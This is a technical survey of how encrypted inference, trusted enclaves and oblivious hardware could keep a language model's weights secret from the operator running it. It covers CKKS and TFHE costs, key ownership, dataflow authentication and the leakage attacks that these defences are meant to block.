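A mixture-of-experts layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router, which is a set of weights that scores every expert for each token. The machine runs only the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs. The router's weights are secret, and so is the token's internal representation, which depends on earlier weights. The choice of experts is therefore control flow that depends on secrets. An operator can observe this choice without a precise clock by watching which matrices the machine reads, and each choice leaks some information about the router's weights.

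Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model from Alibaba, has 128 experts in each such layer and runs 8 of them per token. The branch-free form computes

y = m₁g₁E₁(x) + … + m₁₂₈g₁₂₈E₁₂₈(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ is the factor the router gives it, and mᵢ is 1 if the expert is among the best eight and 0 otherwise. This is 128/8 = 16 times the expert work. The model also has parts that every token uses, so the increase for the whole model is smaller. It normally uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion weights per token, and using all of them multiplies the work by roughly 10.7.

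The machine must also compute the mᵢ without revealing them. For each expert, it can count how many others score higher and set mᵢ to 1 if the count is below eight. With 128 experts this takes 128 · 127/2 = 8,128 comparisons, although some encryption schemes can process thousands of them in one operation.

Running all 128 experts takes less work than secretly fetching the eight chosen ones and running only those, unless many tokens share the same choice. Fetching one expert without showing which one means multiplying the matrices of all 128 by encrypted selection bits and adding the results. Doing this eight times processes 1,024 experts' worth of weights, whereas running every expert processes 128. Routing ordinarily keeps the computation for a very large model manageable, but the branch-free version must use all 235 billion weights for every token.

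### Choosing the next token

Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, run the whole generation loop on a server that handles the text only in encrypted form. They fix the number of tokens before the run. At each step, the server computes an encrypted list with a 1 for the highest-scoring token and a 0 for every other token, then multiplies it by a table in which each row is one token's numerical representation. With three tokens and the list (0, 1, 0), the product is the second row. The server processes all three rows without learning which one it obtained.

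Choosing the next token under encryption takes little computation compared with running the network's layers. When Kanpak and Unat enlarged the vocabulary from 65 tokens to the full vocabulary of the 2019 language model GPT-2, the number of the most compute-intensive operations rose by less than 0.5%. The usual alternative is to send the scores to the key holder, who picks a token and returns it encrypted. In their measurements, this reduced the server's time by 2.2% but kept the key holder online for 4.72 hours to generate 16 tokens.

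Many services sample the next token from the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) adapts this sampling to encrypted computation, but the server again holds the weights in plaintext.

### Multiplying by an encrypted weight

Nearly all of this work uses CKKS, a homomorphic scheme for approximate arithmetic named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. One CKKS ciphertext holds thousands of numbers in separate slots, and one operation acts on every slot at once. A ciphertext is a pair of polynomials (c, d) satisfying

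c + d·s ≈ m

where s is the secret key and m encodes the numbers. To multiply by a plaintext p, the server computes (p·c, p·d), which decrypts to p·m. Multiplying two ciphertexts gives

(c₁ + d₁s)(c₂ + d₂s) = c₁c₂ + (c₁d₂ + c₂d₁)s + d₁d₂s²

Multiplying two ciphertexts produces a result with three parts instead of two, and every further multiplication would add more. The server therefore performs relinearization, which uses a published helper key to fold the s² term back into the other two. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) lists this step among the reasons multiplying two ciphertexts takes substantially more computation than other operations.

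With secret weights and public inputs, the first layer still multiplies ciphertexts by ordinary numbers. Its outputs are ciphertexts because they depend on the weights, so every later layer multiplies one ciphertext by another. *Encrypt What Matters* (2026) studies how encrypted dependencies spread when only part of a user's input is secret, and saves work by encrypting only the computations that depend on that part. Similarly, an owner who has retrained only the last few layers of a public model could run the earlier layers unencrypted on public inputs. If all the weights are secret, every layer has to run encrypted.

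Timings from Fan and colleagues give a rough estimate of the difference. Their server holds the weights of Llama-3-8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion weights, in plaintext. For a 128-token input, the server takes 5.32 seconds to do the first layer's roughly 28 billion multiplications by the weight matrices. It takes another 0.80 seconds to do about 134 million multiplications in attention, where both values are encrypted. Each multiplication of two encrypted values therefore takes about thirty times as long. The comparison is crude, because the attention matrices are small and use a different layout, but it suggests why inference with encrypted weights would be much slower than the published results.

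Encrypting the weights also increases storage. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) uses ciphertexts with 32,768 slots, each made of two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients. Each coefficient needs about 16 bytes to leave room for one multiplication. A ciphertext holding 32,768 weights therefore takes about 2 · 65,536 · 16 bytes, or 64 bytes per weight. At that rate, an 8-billion-weight model that normally occupies 16 gigabytes takes about 512. Even plaintext weights take hundreds of gigabytes once encoded for CKKS, but a server that holds them in plaintext can keep a compact copy and encode pieces as needed, as *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does. A server can't do this if it has only ciphertexts.

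*Fiona* (2026) describes an execution plan that is fixed before any query arrives and is independent of the encrypted inputs. This description can mislead a model owner, because the plan is data-oblivious only with respect to the user's inputs. It includes the weights as plaintext operands, which the operator can read.

### Polynomials, tables and bootstrapping

CKKS offers addition, multiplication and shifting of slots, so everything else has to become a polynomial. On the interval from −1 to 1, for example, the polynomial

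p(x) = x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16

stays within 1/16 of ReLU. At x = 1 it gives 1.0625 instead of 1, and at x = −1 it gives 0.0625 instead of 0. There is no branch left in it. Outside the interval it is useless: at x = 3 it gives about 6. A real network needs a wider interval and a smaller error, and both raise the degree of the polynomial.

To see how far they could reduce the polynomials' degrees, Fan and colleagues added random errors of increasing size to the unencrypted model's activations and measured how well it still predicted text. The smooth activation function that Llama uses in place of ReLU tolerated the errors well, so they could reduce the combined degree of its polynomials over 32 layers from 2,048 to 736. They stress that this method only finds candidates, and that the finished polynomials must be tested separately because their errors differ from random ones.

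Other schemes evaluate tables instead. *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference* (2026) builds on TFHE, a scheme that lets the server look up an encrypted value in a table exactly. The server writes the table's entries, say 6, 7, 3 and 5, into a polynomial and rotates it by the encrypted index. If the index is 2 (counting from 0), the entry 3 moves to the front, and the server extracts it without seeing the index.

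A single table of 2,048 entries gives only about 11 bits of precision, and the server must process values one by one. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) therefore assigns each function to the scheme that suits it. For a softmax over 1,024 scores, it computes the exponentials in CKKS and the single division in TFHE, which takes 22.2 seconds, against 44.1 with CKKS alone and 57.9 with TFHE alone. Precision strongly affects the results. On four models of 7 to 9 billion weights, an earlier system with single tables raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 116% on average, while ROSETTA raised it by 1.4%.

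A CKKS ciphertext also starts with a fixed number of levels, and each multiplication in a sequence uses one. When none remain, the server has to bootstrap. In effect, it runs the decryption procedure on the ciphertext while everything stays encrypted, using an encrypted copy of the secret key. This produces a new ciphertext of the same numbers with its levels restored. The security of this step depends on the further assumption that publishing an encryption of the key under itself does no harm.

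In Kanpak and Unat's set-up, a ciphertext has 13 usable levels after each bootstrap, and a bootstrap takes 368.4 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H100, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication. One token of GPT-2 small requires 1,072 bootstraps, which take about 395 of the 544 seconds needed for that token. The number of levels a ciphertext has left depends only on public quantities such as the architecture and the length of the text. Kanpak and Unat can therefore schedule every bootstrap in advance, and the operator learns nothing about the secrets from the schedule.

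Some systems avoid both polynomials and bootstrapping by sending each activation to the key holder, who decrypts it, applies the function and returns a new ciphertext. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) tests this design on a network of 12 transformer blocks, with the user holding the key. One input took 1.86 hours on a data-centre GPU. According to the paper, the user sees the values on both sides of every shallow segment and can recover that segment's weights by ordinary regression. If a segment computes y = Wx and x has 1,000 entries, 1,000 independent inputs determine W.

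### Whose key

Everything above assumes a single key. When the weights and the inputs have different owners, who is protected from whom depends on who holds that key.

If the model owner holds the decryption key, users encrypt their inputs under the owner's public key, and the owner can decrypt them. If the user holds it, the owner must encrypt the weights separately under each user's key, and a user who obtains those ciphertexts from the operator can decrypt the model. *FHEON* (2025) describes a cloud that runs an encrypted model on a user's encrypted data and returns a result only the user decrypts. With an ordinary single-key scheme, this protects the weights only if the user and the operator do not cooperate, so it gives no protection when one company is both.

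Multi-key schemes let each party encrypt under its own key. Let the owner's key be s and the user's key t, and suppose the owner has encrypted m₁ as (c₁, d₁) and the user has encrypted m₂ as (c₂, d₂). Their sum is a ciphertext with three parts,

(c₁ + c₂) + d₁s + d₂t ≈ m₁ + m₂

and only the two keys together can open it. A product also contains terms such as s·t, which the server removes with helper keys from both parties. The owner encrypts the weights once and new users can join later, but ciphertexts grow with the number of keys involved.

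In a threshold scheme, the parties set up a joint key s + t beforehand without either learning the sum. Ciphertexts keep their normal size. To decrypt (c, d), the owner computes d·s and adds random noise, the user computes d·t, and the user adds both results to c. The group is fixed, so adding a user requires a new joint key and encrypting all the weights again.

Both approaches require the owner to take part in every decryption, although the owner's share of the computation is small. Neither stops a colluding user and operator from submitting an encrypted weight for decryption in place of an answer.

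Secret sharing avoids keys. *CRYPTFLOW* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) compiles ordinary machine-learning code into a three-party protocol that hides both the model and the query. It ran ResNet-50, an image network, in about 30 seconds. The protocol tolerates only one dishonest party out of three, so it does not protect against an operator who controls all the machines.

### How a compiler removes the branches

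Few programmers would write a network in this form by hand. In Google's HEIR compiler, Ali and colleagues represent values the programmer marks as secret with a type that can wrap any other type, such as an integer or a table of integers. The compiler groups operations on secret values into blocks and applies standard optimizations inside each block as though nothing were secret. It then moves operations that involve only public values out of the block. To compute p·q·w, where p and q are public and the weight w is secret, the server can multiply p by q in ordinary arithmetic and needs only one operation on a ciphertext.

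Further passes deal with control flow. HEIR replaces a branch on a secret condition with the merge that Mitchell and colleagues use, provided both sides are safe to run. A loop with a secret condition always runs to a public limit, which the programmer must supply. To read a table entry at a secret position, the compiled program goes through all the positions and selects the right entry.

These conversions depend on which values are marked, so they protect the weights only if the programmer marked them. A program that marks the user's input but loads the weights as constants compiles without errors or warnings.

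### Encrypted language models in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, *Cerium* (2025), which describes a system that spreads encrypted inference over several GPUs, stated that no earlier work had reported an end-to-end encrypted run of Llama-3-8B. For comparison, it used BERT-Base, a much smaller model that classifies text, and ran it in 19.6 seconds. Several results for Llama-3-8B followed in 2026.

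| Work | Model | Hardware | Time | Weights encrypted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | one H100 | 94.5 s to process 128 input tokens | no |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | eight RTX PRO 6000 | 21.6 s to process 128 input tokens | no |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | one H100 | 366.4 s to process 128 input tokens | no |
| Cachemir, Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | one A100 | 97 s per generated token | no |
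| ROSETTA, Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | one A100 | 311 s per generated token | no |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | one H100 | 544 s per generated token | no |

The server processes all 128 input tokens together, which makes good use of the space in its ciphertexts. When it generates output, it handles one token at a time and must finish each before starting the next.

Cachemir's generation time of 97 seconds per token is a sum of separately timed parts. When the ROSETTA team rebuilt Cachemir in their own software, a token took 490 seconds, five times as long, so the published numbers for Cachemir and ROSETTA can't be compared directly. Kanpak and Unat ran GPT-2 small from end to end, though with random weights, which take the same time as trained ones because the schedule is fixed. They did not run Llama-3-8B, but calculated that it would take at least 1,569 seconds per token.

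The last column matters most to a model owner. In every row, the server holds the weights in plaintext, and the encryption protects the user's text. Cachemir and ROSETTA are also designed to keep the weights confidential, but only from the user. Fan and colleagues explicitly do not try to protect the weights. Encrypting the weights would mean that almost all the multiplications in these systems involve two ciphertexts, which is slower, so the times in the table are better read as lower bounds for confidential weights than as estimates. The medical network of Fischer and colleagues had encrypted weights and answered in under a second, but it was tiny by comparison.

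### When a decrypted answer exposes the key

Someone eventually has to decrypt the answer, and with CKKS this step carries a risk of its own. Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that an observer who sees a ciphertext together with its exact decryption can compute the secret key. The algebra is short. CKKS treats the small error that encryption adds as part of the approximate result, so decryption returns v = c + d·s, error included. The observer knows c, d and v, and only s is missing:

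s = (v − c) / d

In a small example with whole numbers modulo 97, let the secret key be s = 5 and let d = 12. If the decrypted value is v = 30, then c = 30 − 60 = −30, which is 67 modulo 97. The observer computes v − c = 30 − 67 = −37, which is 60 modulo 97, and divides by 12 to recover the key, 5. Real keys are polynomials with tens of thousands of coefficients, but the equation is the same, and Li and Micciancio recovered keys from several widely used software libraries. In exact schemes, decryption rounds the error away, and the equation no longer holds without it.

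The attack is consistent with the security proof of CKKS because the standard definition gives the attacker ciphertexts but never a decryption. Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger definition that includes decrypted results. Cheon, Hong and Kim replied that the key holder can stop the attack by adding random noise to each result before releasing it. Researchers then disputed how much noise is enough. Li, Micciancio, Schultz and Sorrell (2022) derived an amount that supports a security proof, but it either removes many bits of the answer's precision or requires larger ciphertexts. Guo and colleagues (2024) then recovered keys from implementations that had matched the noise to the error of a typical computation instead of the worst case.

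Kanpak and Unat can ignore the attack because the user holds the key, decrypts only the final output and returns nothing to the server. The genomic system adds no noise for a similar reason, because its user sends back only newly encrypted values. This argument fails when the key protects the model owner's weights, because the decrypted answers go to customers, and an operator with a customer account has both the ciphertext of an answer and its decryption. If the service releases scores at full precision without noise, a single answer may be enough for the operator to decrypt the whole model. Returning only the chosen words discloses far less about v, but the security argument requires noise of a proven size.

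## Releasing branch decisions on encrypted values

Fully homomorphic encryption hides a program's control flow by making the server run every branch. A compromise that needs less computation keeps the values encrypted but lets the operator see which branch the program takes. The server then runs only that branch and can use simpler encryption schemes for the arithmetic. For a neuron, the operator never sees the weights or the sum z, but does see whether z is positive. How much this reveals depends mainly on whether the operator can choose what the program tests.

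### Choosing an encryption scheme for each variable

The simpler schemes each support one kind of operation on encrypted numbers. ElGamal supports multiplication, Paillier supports addition, and searchable encryption lets a server test a number without decrypting it. Three research compilers, MrCrypt, JCrypt and AutoCrypt, use type inference to choose a scheme for each variable based on what the program does with it.

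A neuron computes z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b, with both the weights and the inputs encrypted. The variable w1 needs an encryption scheme that supports multiplication, b needs one that supports addition, and z needs one that supports comparison. The product w1·x1 comes out of a multiplication and goes into an addition, so someone with the key has to decrypt it and encrypt it again under the additive scheme.

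Fischer and colleagues describe the limits of each compiler. MrCrypt's designers tested it only on short fragments of data-processing programs, and it could not run several of them. JCrypt's improved inference handles more programs, but it never converts a value from one scheme to another, so it cannot handle the neuron. AutoCrypt does convert values, but its designers saw that conversions could be dangerous and prohibited any from a homomorphic scheme to a searchable one. An AutoCrypt program may therefore branch on an encrypted input but not on anything it has computed from encrypted inputs, which rules out the test z > 0.

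### From one bit to the whole value

AutoCrypt's restriction is justified. The binary search that finds a 4-bit number in four tests, by adding constants to the ciphertext and repeating the test, also works on much larger numbers. Each test halves the number of candidates, so finding one of N possible values takes about log₂ N tests, or 20 for a million values.

A conversion service makes this attack easy. The service can run in an enclave that holds the keys and converts values on the cloud machine, which saves a round trip to the client, but the operator's software decides when to call it and with which ciphertexts. Kerschbaum's *Building Secure (Cloud) Applications Using Intel's SGX* calls such an enclave a "conversion oracle" that turns a partial leak into a full one. SGX is Intel's technology for running part of an application in an enclave.

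This search easily recovers weights. The network that Fischer and colleagues later encrypted stores numbers to six decimal places, so a weight between −1 and 1 has about two million possible values, and the search identifies it in 21 tests.

### Tying each test to its place in the program

Kerschbaum and Fischer helped design a defence called dataflow authentication. It still lets the operator see the outcome of each test, but the enclave decrypts a value only if it came from the computation that the original program prescribes.

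A compiler prepares the program on the client's side. It first rewrites the code so that every variable receives its value at exactly one place in the text, a standard form known as single static assignment. If the original assigns to y in two branches, the new version assigns to y1 in one and y2 in the other, then merges them. A variable's name now identifies a location in the program. The compiler next infers whether each variable needs the adding, multiplying or comparing type, and inserts a call to the enclave wherever a value has to change type. The neuron becomes:

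```
p1 = w1 * x1
p2 = w2 * x2
q1 = convertToAdd(p1, "q1")
q2 = convertToAdd(p2, "q2")
z  = q1 + q2 + b
d  = isPositive(z, "d")
if d then y1 = z else y2 = 0
y  = merge(y1, y2)
```

For each call, the compiler calculates a secret authentication label from the names of the variables that should have been used to compute the value. These labels are numbers, unrelated to the "secret" and "public" labels of a type checker. The label for q1 comes from the names w1 and x1, and the label for d comes from q1, q2 and b. The client checks the enclave by attestation and then sends it the labels and the key.

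When the program calls isPositive, the enclave looks up the label for "d" and tries to decrypt z with it. If the label does not match, the enclave stops. If it matches, the enclave returns the test result unencrypted. The conversion routines work the same way, except that they return the value encrypted under the new scheme and the new name. The enclave also stores the constants used in comparisons, because otherwise an operator could get the same effect as shifting the value by editing a threshold in the program text.

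If an operator adds an encrypted 4 to z before the test, decryption now fails because the altered value has the wrong label, and it fails before the enclave reveals the branch decision.

### An encryption scheme that checks where a value came from

For this to work, labels have to survive arithmetic on ciphertexts. Fischer and colleagues constructed a scheme in which they do, called homomorphic authenticated symmetric encryption. The multiplying version extends ElGamal. All calculations are modulo a large prime, with a fixed number g. The secret key contains three numbers, x, y and a, and a function H that turns a variable's name into a random-looking number l. To encrypt m, the client draws a fresh random r and computes three numbers:

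u = gʳ, v = gˣʳ · m, w = gʸʳ · mᵃ · l

The first two form an ordinary ElGamal ciphertext. The third ties the message to the name. To multiply two encrypted numbers, the server multiplies their ciphertexts part by part, which also multiplies their labels. To decrypt a result that should have label L, the enclave computes m = v/uˣ and accepts it only if

uʸ · mᵃ · L = w

A toy example of the check uses the prime 23, with g = 2, x = 3, y = 2 and a = 5. The weight 3, with label 2 and r = 1, encrypts to (2, 1, 12). The input 4, with label 9 and r = 2, encrypts to (4, 3, 3). Their product is (8, 3, 13), which decrypts to 12. With the expected label 2·9 = 18, the left side of the check is 13, which equals w. Suppose the operator instead submits the encrypted weight, (2, 1, 12), where the enclave expects the product. It decrypts to 3, and the left side is 16 while w is 12, so the enclave stops.

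To get a different message past the check, the operator would have to change w by a factor that depends on the secret exponent a. If H behaves like a random function, a forgery succeeds with probability 1/q, where q is the number of elements in the group. This probability is 1/11 in the toy example and negligible with the 1,536-bit prime in the implementation. The messages stay secret under the standard assumption that certain problems in such groups are hard.

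The adding version encrypts gᵐ instead of the message m, so multiplying ciphertexts adds the messages. Decryption yields gᵐ, and recovering m from it requires computing a discrete logarithm, which is practical only for small m. The scheme therefore splits each number into remainders. With the moduli 3, 5 and 7, for example, 52 becomes (1, 2, 3) and 10 becomes (1, 0, 3). Adding them gives (2, 2, 6), the remainders of 62. The enclave looks up each small logarithm in a table.

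The hidden remainders grow with every addition and eventually outgrow the table. *Computing on Encrypted Data using Trusted Execution Environments* (Fischer, 2021) reports a benchmark in which decryption time was almost constant up to 1,000 additions and then rose steeply. Sending the running total to the enclave for re-encryption after every 4,000 additions kept the time nearly constant up to 100,000 additions. Long weighted sums are therefore possible, but they require more enclave calls.

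Checking a label takes the same time however long the computation was, because the compiler has already worked out the label. Fischer and colleagues point to an earlier authenticated scheme that was fully homomorphic, but in which decryption took as much work as the computation itself. An enclave using that scheme would save no work by leaving the computation to the untrusted machine.

### One name, one encryption

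The security proofs assume that each name is used for only one encryption. The published design makes this hard to guarantee, because the compiler computes the labels once and the client may then run the program many times with the same keys.

Suppose a user submits 4 as x1 in one run and 8 in the next, and both ciphertexts carry the label for x1. The operator can divide the second ciphertext by the first, part by part. The labels cancel, leaving a valid encryption of 2 with no label. The operator can multiply this into any product in the network, any number of times, and the enclave will accept the result. If the operator submitted those inputs through a customer account, it also knows that the factor is 2. It can then double a hidden value repeatedly and watch for when a later test changes. This is a form of the search that the labels were supposed to prevent.

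A deployment would need new names, and so new labels, for every run. A line inside a loop also needs a new name and label each time it executes, because it has only one name in the program text.

### Interference equivalence

Fischer and colleagues aim for a property they call interference equivalence. A program that openly branches on z cannot satisfy noninterference, so they require only that no change by the operator makes the program leak more than it already did.

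Let P be the original program and tr(P) any version of it that the operator can produce. Write M↓C for the part of the memory M that holds secrets the program does not deliberately release, and =ₗ for agreement on everything public. The requirement is that, for all M1, M2 and tr,

if P(M1↓C) =ₗ P(M2↓C), then tr(P)(M1↓C) =ₗ tr(P)(M2↓C)

In the neuron, z = 3 and z = 7 lead to the same branch, so the operator must not be able to tell them apart by modifying the code. The binary search tells them apart by adding −4 and testing again.

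The argument for the property uses a program dependency graph, a diagram with an arrow from each value to everything that depends on it. Information can flow from a secret to a public location only along a path of arrows. An altered program that leaked more than the original would need at least one new arrow. A new arrow changes the set of variables that feed some value, so the value's label no longer matches and the enclave will not decrypt it. To get around this, an operator would have to forge a label, which the encryption scheme rules out.

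This argument is a convincing outline but not a full proof. The formal security games let the attacker request encryptions but omit the enclave's answers to comparisons, which a real operator sees. The graph also has only one node per name, so combining values from two different runs adds no arrow to it, and the argument does not cover the attack with reused names.

Even a complete proof would give a model owner a guarantee only relative to what the program itself leaks. A program that branches on each bit of a weight in turn reveals the whole weight, yet it satisfies interference equivalence because the operator cannot make it leak more. Fischer and colleagues accept this, treating every branch on an encrypted value as a leak the programmer intended, and suggest data-oblivious algorithms where the leak is unacceptable. The security theorem of Mitchell and colleagues makes a comparable exception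 for revealed values, but it covers only an operator who runs the program as given, whereas dataflow authentication is designed for one who does not.

### Searching through the inputs

An operator may not need to alter the program to learn about the weights. For the neuron with weights 3 and −2 and bias 1, setting x1 to 0 gives z = 1 − 2·x2, so the branch changes at x2 = 0.5. A user who can see the branches can find that point to within a millionth in 20 queries by bisecting the interval from 0 to 1, which reveals the ratio of the bias to the second weight. Repeating the search on x1 with x2 set to 0 gives the ratio of the bias to the first weight. Together, the two ratios determine the neuron up to a common positive factor. All these runs follow the prescribed dataflow, so all the labels match.

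Fischer and colleagues discuss the same weakness in their other example, an online shop that gives a 5% discount above $250 and 10% above $500 and wants to hide these rules from the cloud operator. Each checkout shows the operator how an encrypted total compares with a threshold, and they acknowledge that enough checkouts may reveal the thresholds. They consider how much effort this takes to be the relevant question, since repeated queries can expose the constants in almost any computation. An attacker who sees a network's internal branches can learn far more about its weights from such queries than one who sees only the answers.

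In their setting, a trusted client owns the program, the data and the key, and there is no separate user. This seriously restricts a model owner with customers. The scheme is symmetric, so whoever encrypts an input holds the key that also decrypts the weights. Customers cannot have that key, so they would have to send their inputs to the owner, or to another enclave, for encryption.

### The breast-cancer network

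Fischer and colleagues tested a network from Neuroph, a Java framework for neural networks. The network takes measurements from an image of a breast tumour and predicts whether the tumour is malignant. They trained it on 70% of the data, encrypted every weight, and drew encrypted inputs from the other 30%.

One evaluation of the encrypted network took 0.86 seconds on a desktop computer, about 677 times as long as the unencrypted version. *Computation on Encrypted Data using Data Flow Authentication* (Fischer, Fuhry and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the encrypted network made the same prediction as the original for every input.

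The server performed 1,096 operations on ciphertexts outside the enclave, half of them multiplications and half additions. The enclave performed fewer operations, 620, but took 98% of the total 0.86 seconds.

This happens because a neuron multiplies before it adds, so the enclave has to convert every product to another encryption scheme before the server can add it. The number of enclave calls therefore grows with the number of weights. The network needed 548 conversions for its 548 multiplications, plus 36 in the other direction. In the shop, by contrast, the server adds all the prices under one scheme and calls the enclave two or three times at the end, whether the cart holds ten items or a hundred.

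The remaining 36 enclave operations are comparisons with a constant. Fischer and colleagues also write in the 2020 paper that the network makes no control-flow decisions based on its weights or the client's input, so an operator learns nothing sensitive by watching the branches. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 36 comparisons. The 2017 version reports the same comparisons but does not make the claim. No version identifies the values that the enclave compares.

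The comparisons most likely occur in the activation function, which turns each neuron's sum into its output. Smooth activation functions need an exponential, but the reported operations include only additions, multiplications, conversions and comparisons. A piecewise linear function like ReLU needs only these operations, and uses comparisons to select the piece. The comparisons could also come from a range check, which numerical code often uses to return a fixed value when a sum is extremely large. Either would test a value computed from the weights, and the enclave returns the results of such tests unencrypted.

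A range check that never triggers reveals almost nothing to the operator, whereas tests that select a piece of an activation function could reveal up to 36 bits about the weights and the input in each evaluation. An owner could find out which of the two explanations is correct by running the program with different weights and recording whether the result of any comparison changes.

### Moving all the arithmetic into the enclave

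Fischer and colleagues published a journal version in 2022 with a second form of dataflow authentication, which Fischer's dissertation describes in detail. This second form drops homomorphic encryption. The program outside the enclave still determines which operation comes next, but it sends every operation and its encrypted operands to the enclave.

Each ciphertext contains a value and its label, encrypted together using AES in a mode that detects tampering. To add two numbers, the enclave decrypts both, adds the values, and computes a new label by hashing the name of the operation with the two old labels. It then encrypts the sum and the new label together. The final label is a fingerprint of the whole calculation, including the order of the operands, and the client or the enclave can compare it with the expected one. The method also supports operations, such as division, that the homomorphic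 version lacks.

Fischer measured both versions on the same rented cloud machine, a different one from the desktop computer of 2020.

| | Homomorphic version | AES version |
|---|---|---|
| Additions and multiplications outside the enclave | 1,096 | 0 |
| Additions and multiplications inside the enclave | 0 | 1,096 |
| Conversions | 584 | 0 |
| Comparisons | 36 | 36 |
| Time for one evaluation | 951 ms | 23 ms |
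| Time per evaluation in a batch of 100 | 921 ms | 12.55 ms |
| One evaluation compared with the unencrypted network | about 1,417 times as long | about 35 times as long |

The AES version makes almost twice as many enclave calls but is still 41 times as fast for a single evaluation, because AES takes much less computation than the group arithmetic. The same pattern appears in a program that schedules charging for electric cars, where a simulated day with ten cars took 802 seconds with the homomorphic version and 4 seconds with AES. Fischer suggests that the homomorphic version might do better with a trusted module that takes longer to call.

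Both versions compute on encrypted values but still depend on the enclave for secrecy. In the AES version, the enclave briefly holds every weight unencrypted, and in the homomorphic version it decrypts every product. Its routines must therefore be free of side channels. The design's advantage over putting the whole program in an enclave is that less code has to be trusted. The enclave code is the same for every application, so experts can examine a few short routines once, and a bug in the network's own software exposes only ciphertexts. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier system with specially written machine-learning code inside SGX has less overhead, but it needs a new, carefully checked algorithm for each type of model.

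The breast-cancer network is tiny, and both versions would be too slow for a language model as they stand. A model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token. At the batch rates in the table, these would take about 156 days with the homomorphic version and about 51 hours with AES. Parallel machines would help, and so would enclave calls that process whole vectors. But the more computation each call does, the closer the design comes to running the model in the enclave.

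### Deciding which branches to release

A programmer can reveal less by replacing some branches with the merge that runs both sides, and keep the others for speed. In the second half of the dissertation, Fischer treats this choice as an optimization problem. The owner sets a policy that limits how much the control flow may reveal about each variable. Fischer's policy-aware security and performance trade-off analysis (PASAPTO) looks for versions of the program that comply with the policy and offer the best trade-offs between running time and leakage, which is measured in bits.

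A program with n branches that can each be kept or removed has up to 2ⁿ versions, which is over a million for 20 branches. Fischer proves that a decision version of the problem is NP-hard, so there is no known efficient method that solves every case exactly. He offers two approximate methods, one that improves the program step by step and one that imitates natural selection, and tests them on a sealed-bid auction and a decision tree.

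Fischer also proves that control-flow leakage is not monotonic, so removing a branch can increase it. Suppose an outer test on a secret succeeds once in 16 runs, and the program reaches an inner test on a second secret only when the outer test succeeds. If the inner test is equally likely to go either way, the operator learns about 0.4 bits per run on average. If the programmer hides the outer test by always running both of its sides but keeps the inner branch, the inner test happens in every run and the operator learns one bit each time.

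The trade-off may be simpler for a model owner. Nearly every value in a network depends on the weights, so a policy that allows no leakage about them permits only the branch-free version. With the AES version of dataflow authentication, that need not add much computation. The enclave could return each comparison's outcome as an encrypted 1 or 0, and the program could multiply by it to select the right result. If the 36 comparisons in the breast-cancer network choose between z and zero, as ReLU does, this would add 36 multiplications to the 1,132 operations the enclave already performs.

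## Processors that track or encrypt secrets in hardware

Branch-free code hides the weights only if each instruction behaves the same for all the values it might process. This is not a concern under homomorphic encryption, because the processor handles only ciphertexts. Inside an enclave, however, the processor computes on unencrypted weights, and instruction sets have traditionally offered no guarantees about what the processor's circuits reveal. Several research groups have designed processors that would provide such guarantees. Most of the designs attach a secrecy label to every value, while one keeps secrets encrypted everywhere except inside a small arithmetic unit.

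### What an instruction set leaves open

Software relies on a processor's instruction set, which specifies what each instruction computes, but usually not how long the instruction takes or what traces it leaves in the cache. For example, a compiler for Intel processors can use cmov, a conditional move that copies a value only if a condition holds, to implement the merge that replaces the branch in ReLU. *Data Oblivious ISA Extensions for Side Channel-Resistant and High Performance Computing* (Yu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2019) points out that a processor could execute cmov as a branch followed by an ordinary move. The program would still compute the right answer, but its timing would depend on the secret condition. Intel has said that the way cmov interacts with speculation may change in future processors.

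They list eleven ways in which hardware can undermine data-oblivious code. Some processors take longer to multiply or divide certain numbers, and rebuilding those operations from bitwise ones can make them more than ten times slower. Other items were published proposals that manufacturers may or may not have adopted. With silent stores, for example, a processor skips a write if memory already contains the same value. If a network writes its activations over a block of zeros, silent stores could reveal which neurons produced zero.

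Speculation can leak secrets in a subtler way. A fast processor predicts which way the next branch will go and runs ahead, then discards the work if the prediction was wrong. Yu and colleagues consider a program that decrypts a message in a fixed number of rounds and then uses the result without protecting it, for instance as a memory address. If the processor wrongly predicts that the loop has finished, it uses a half-decrypted value as the address, and a trace of that value stays in the cache even after the processor discards the work. An inference program that runs 32 layers and then looks up the chosen token in a table has the same structure, so it could expose values from an intermediate layer.

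Yu, El Hajj and colleagues state in a later article, *Creating Foundations for Secure Microarchitectures With Data-Oblivious ISA Extensions*, that nobody can write code free of such side channels on commercial processors. ElAtali, Gülmez and colleagues (2025) report in *BLACKOUT* that the major manufacturers have begun to document which instructions take the same time for all operands, and to offer processor modes that enforce this. But these modes do not detect a program that branches on a weight by mistake.

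### Safe and unsafe operands

Yu and colleagues propose an instruction set that declares each operand of each instruction safe or unsafe for confidential data. A programmer marks values as confidential, and the hardware carries that label with every word in registers and memory.

| Value | Operand | What the processor does |
|---|---|---|
| Public | safe or unsafe | runs the instruction with all optimizations |
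| Confidential | safe | hides every effect of the value, for example by switching off an optimization |
| Confidential | unsafe | stops the instruction before it executes |

Arithmetic operands and the condition of a special conditional move are safe. Branch conditions and ordinary memory addresses are unsafe. If the processor reached the stopped instruction through a wrong prediction, it discards the instruction and continues. Otherwise it terminates the program. In the decryption example, the half-finished value still has its confidential label, so the processor stops the lookup before it reaches the cache.

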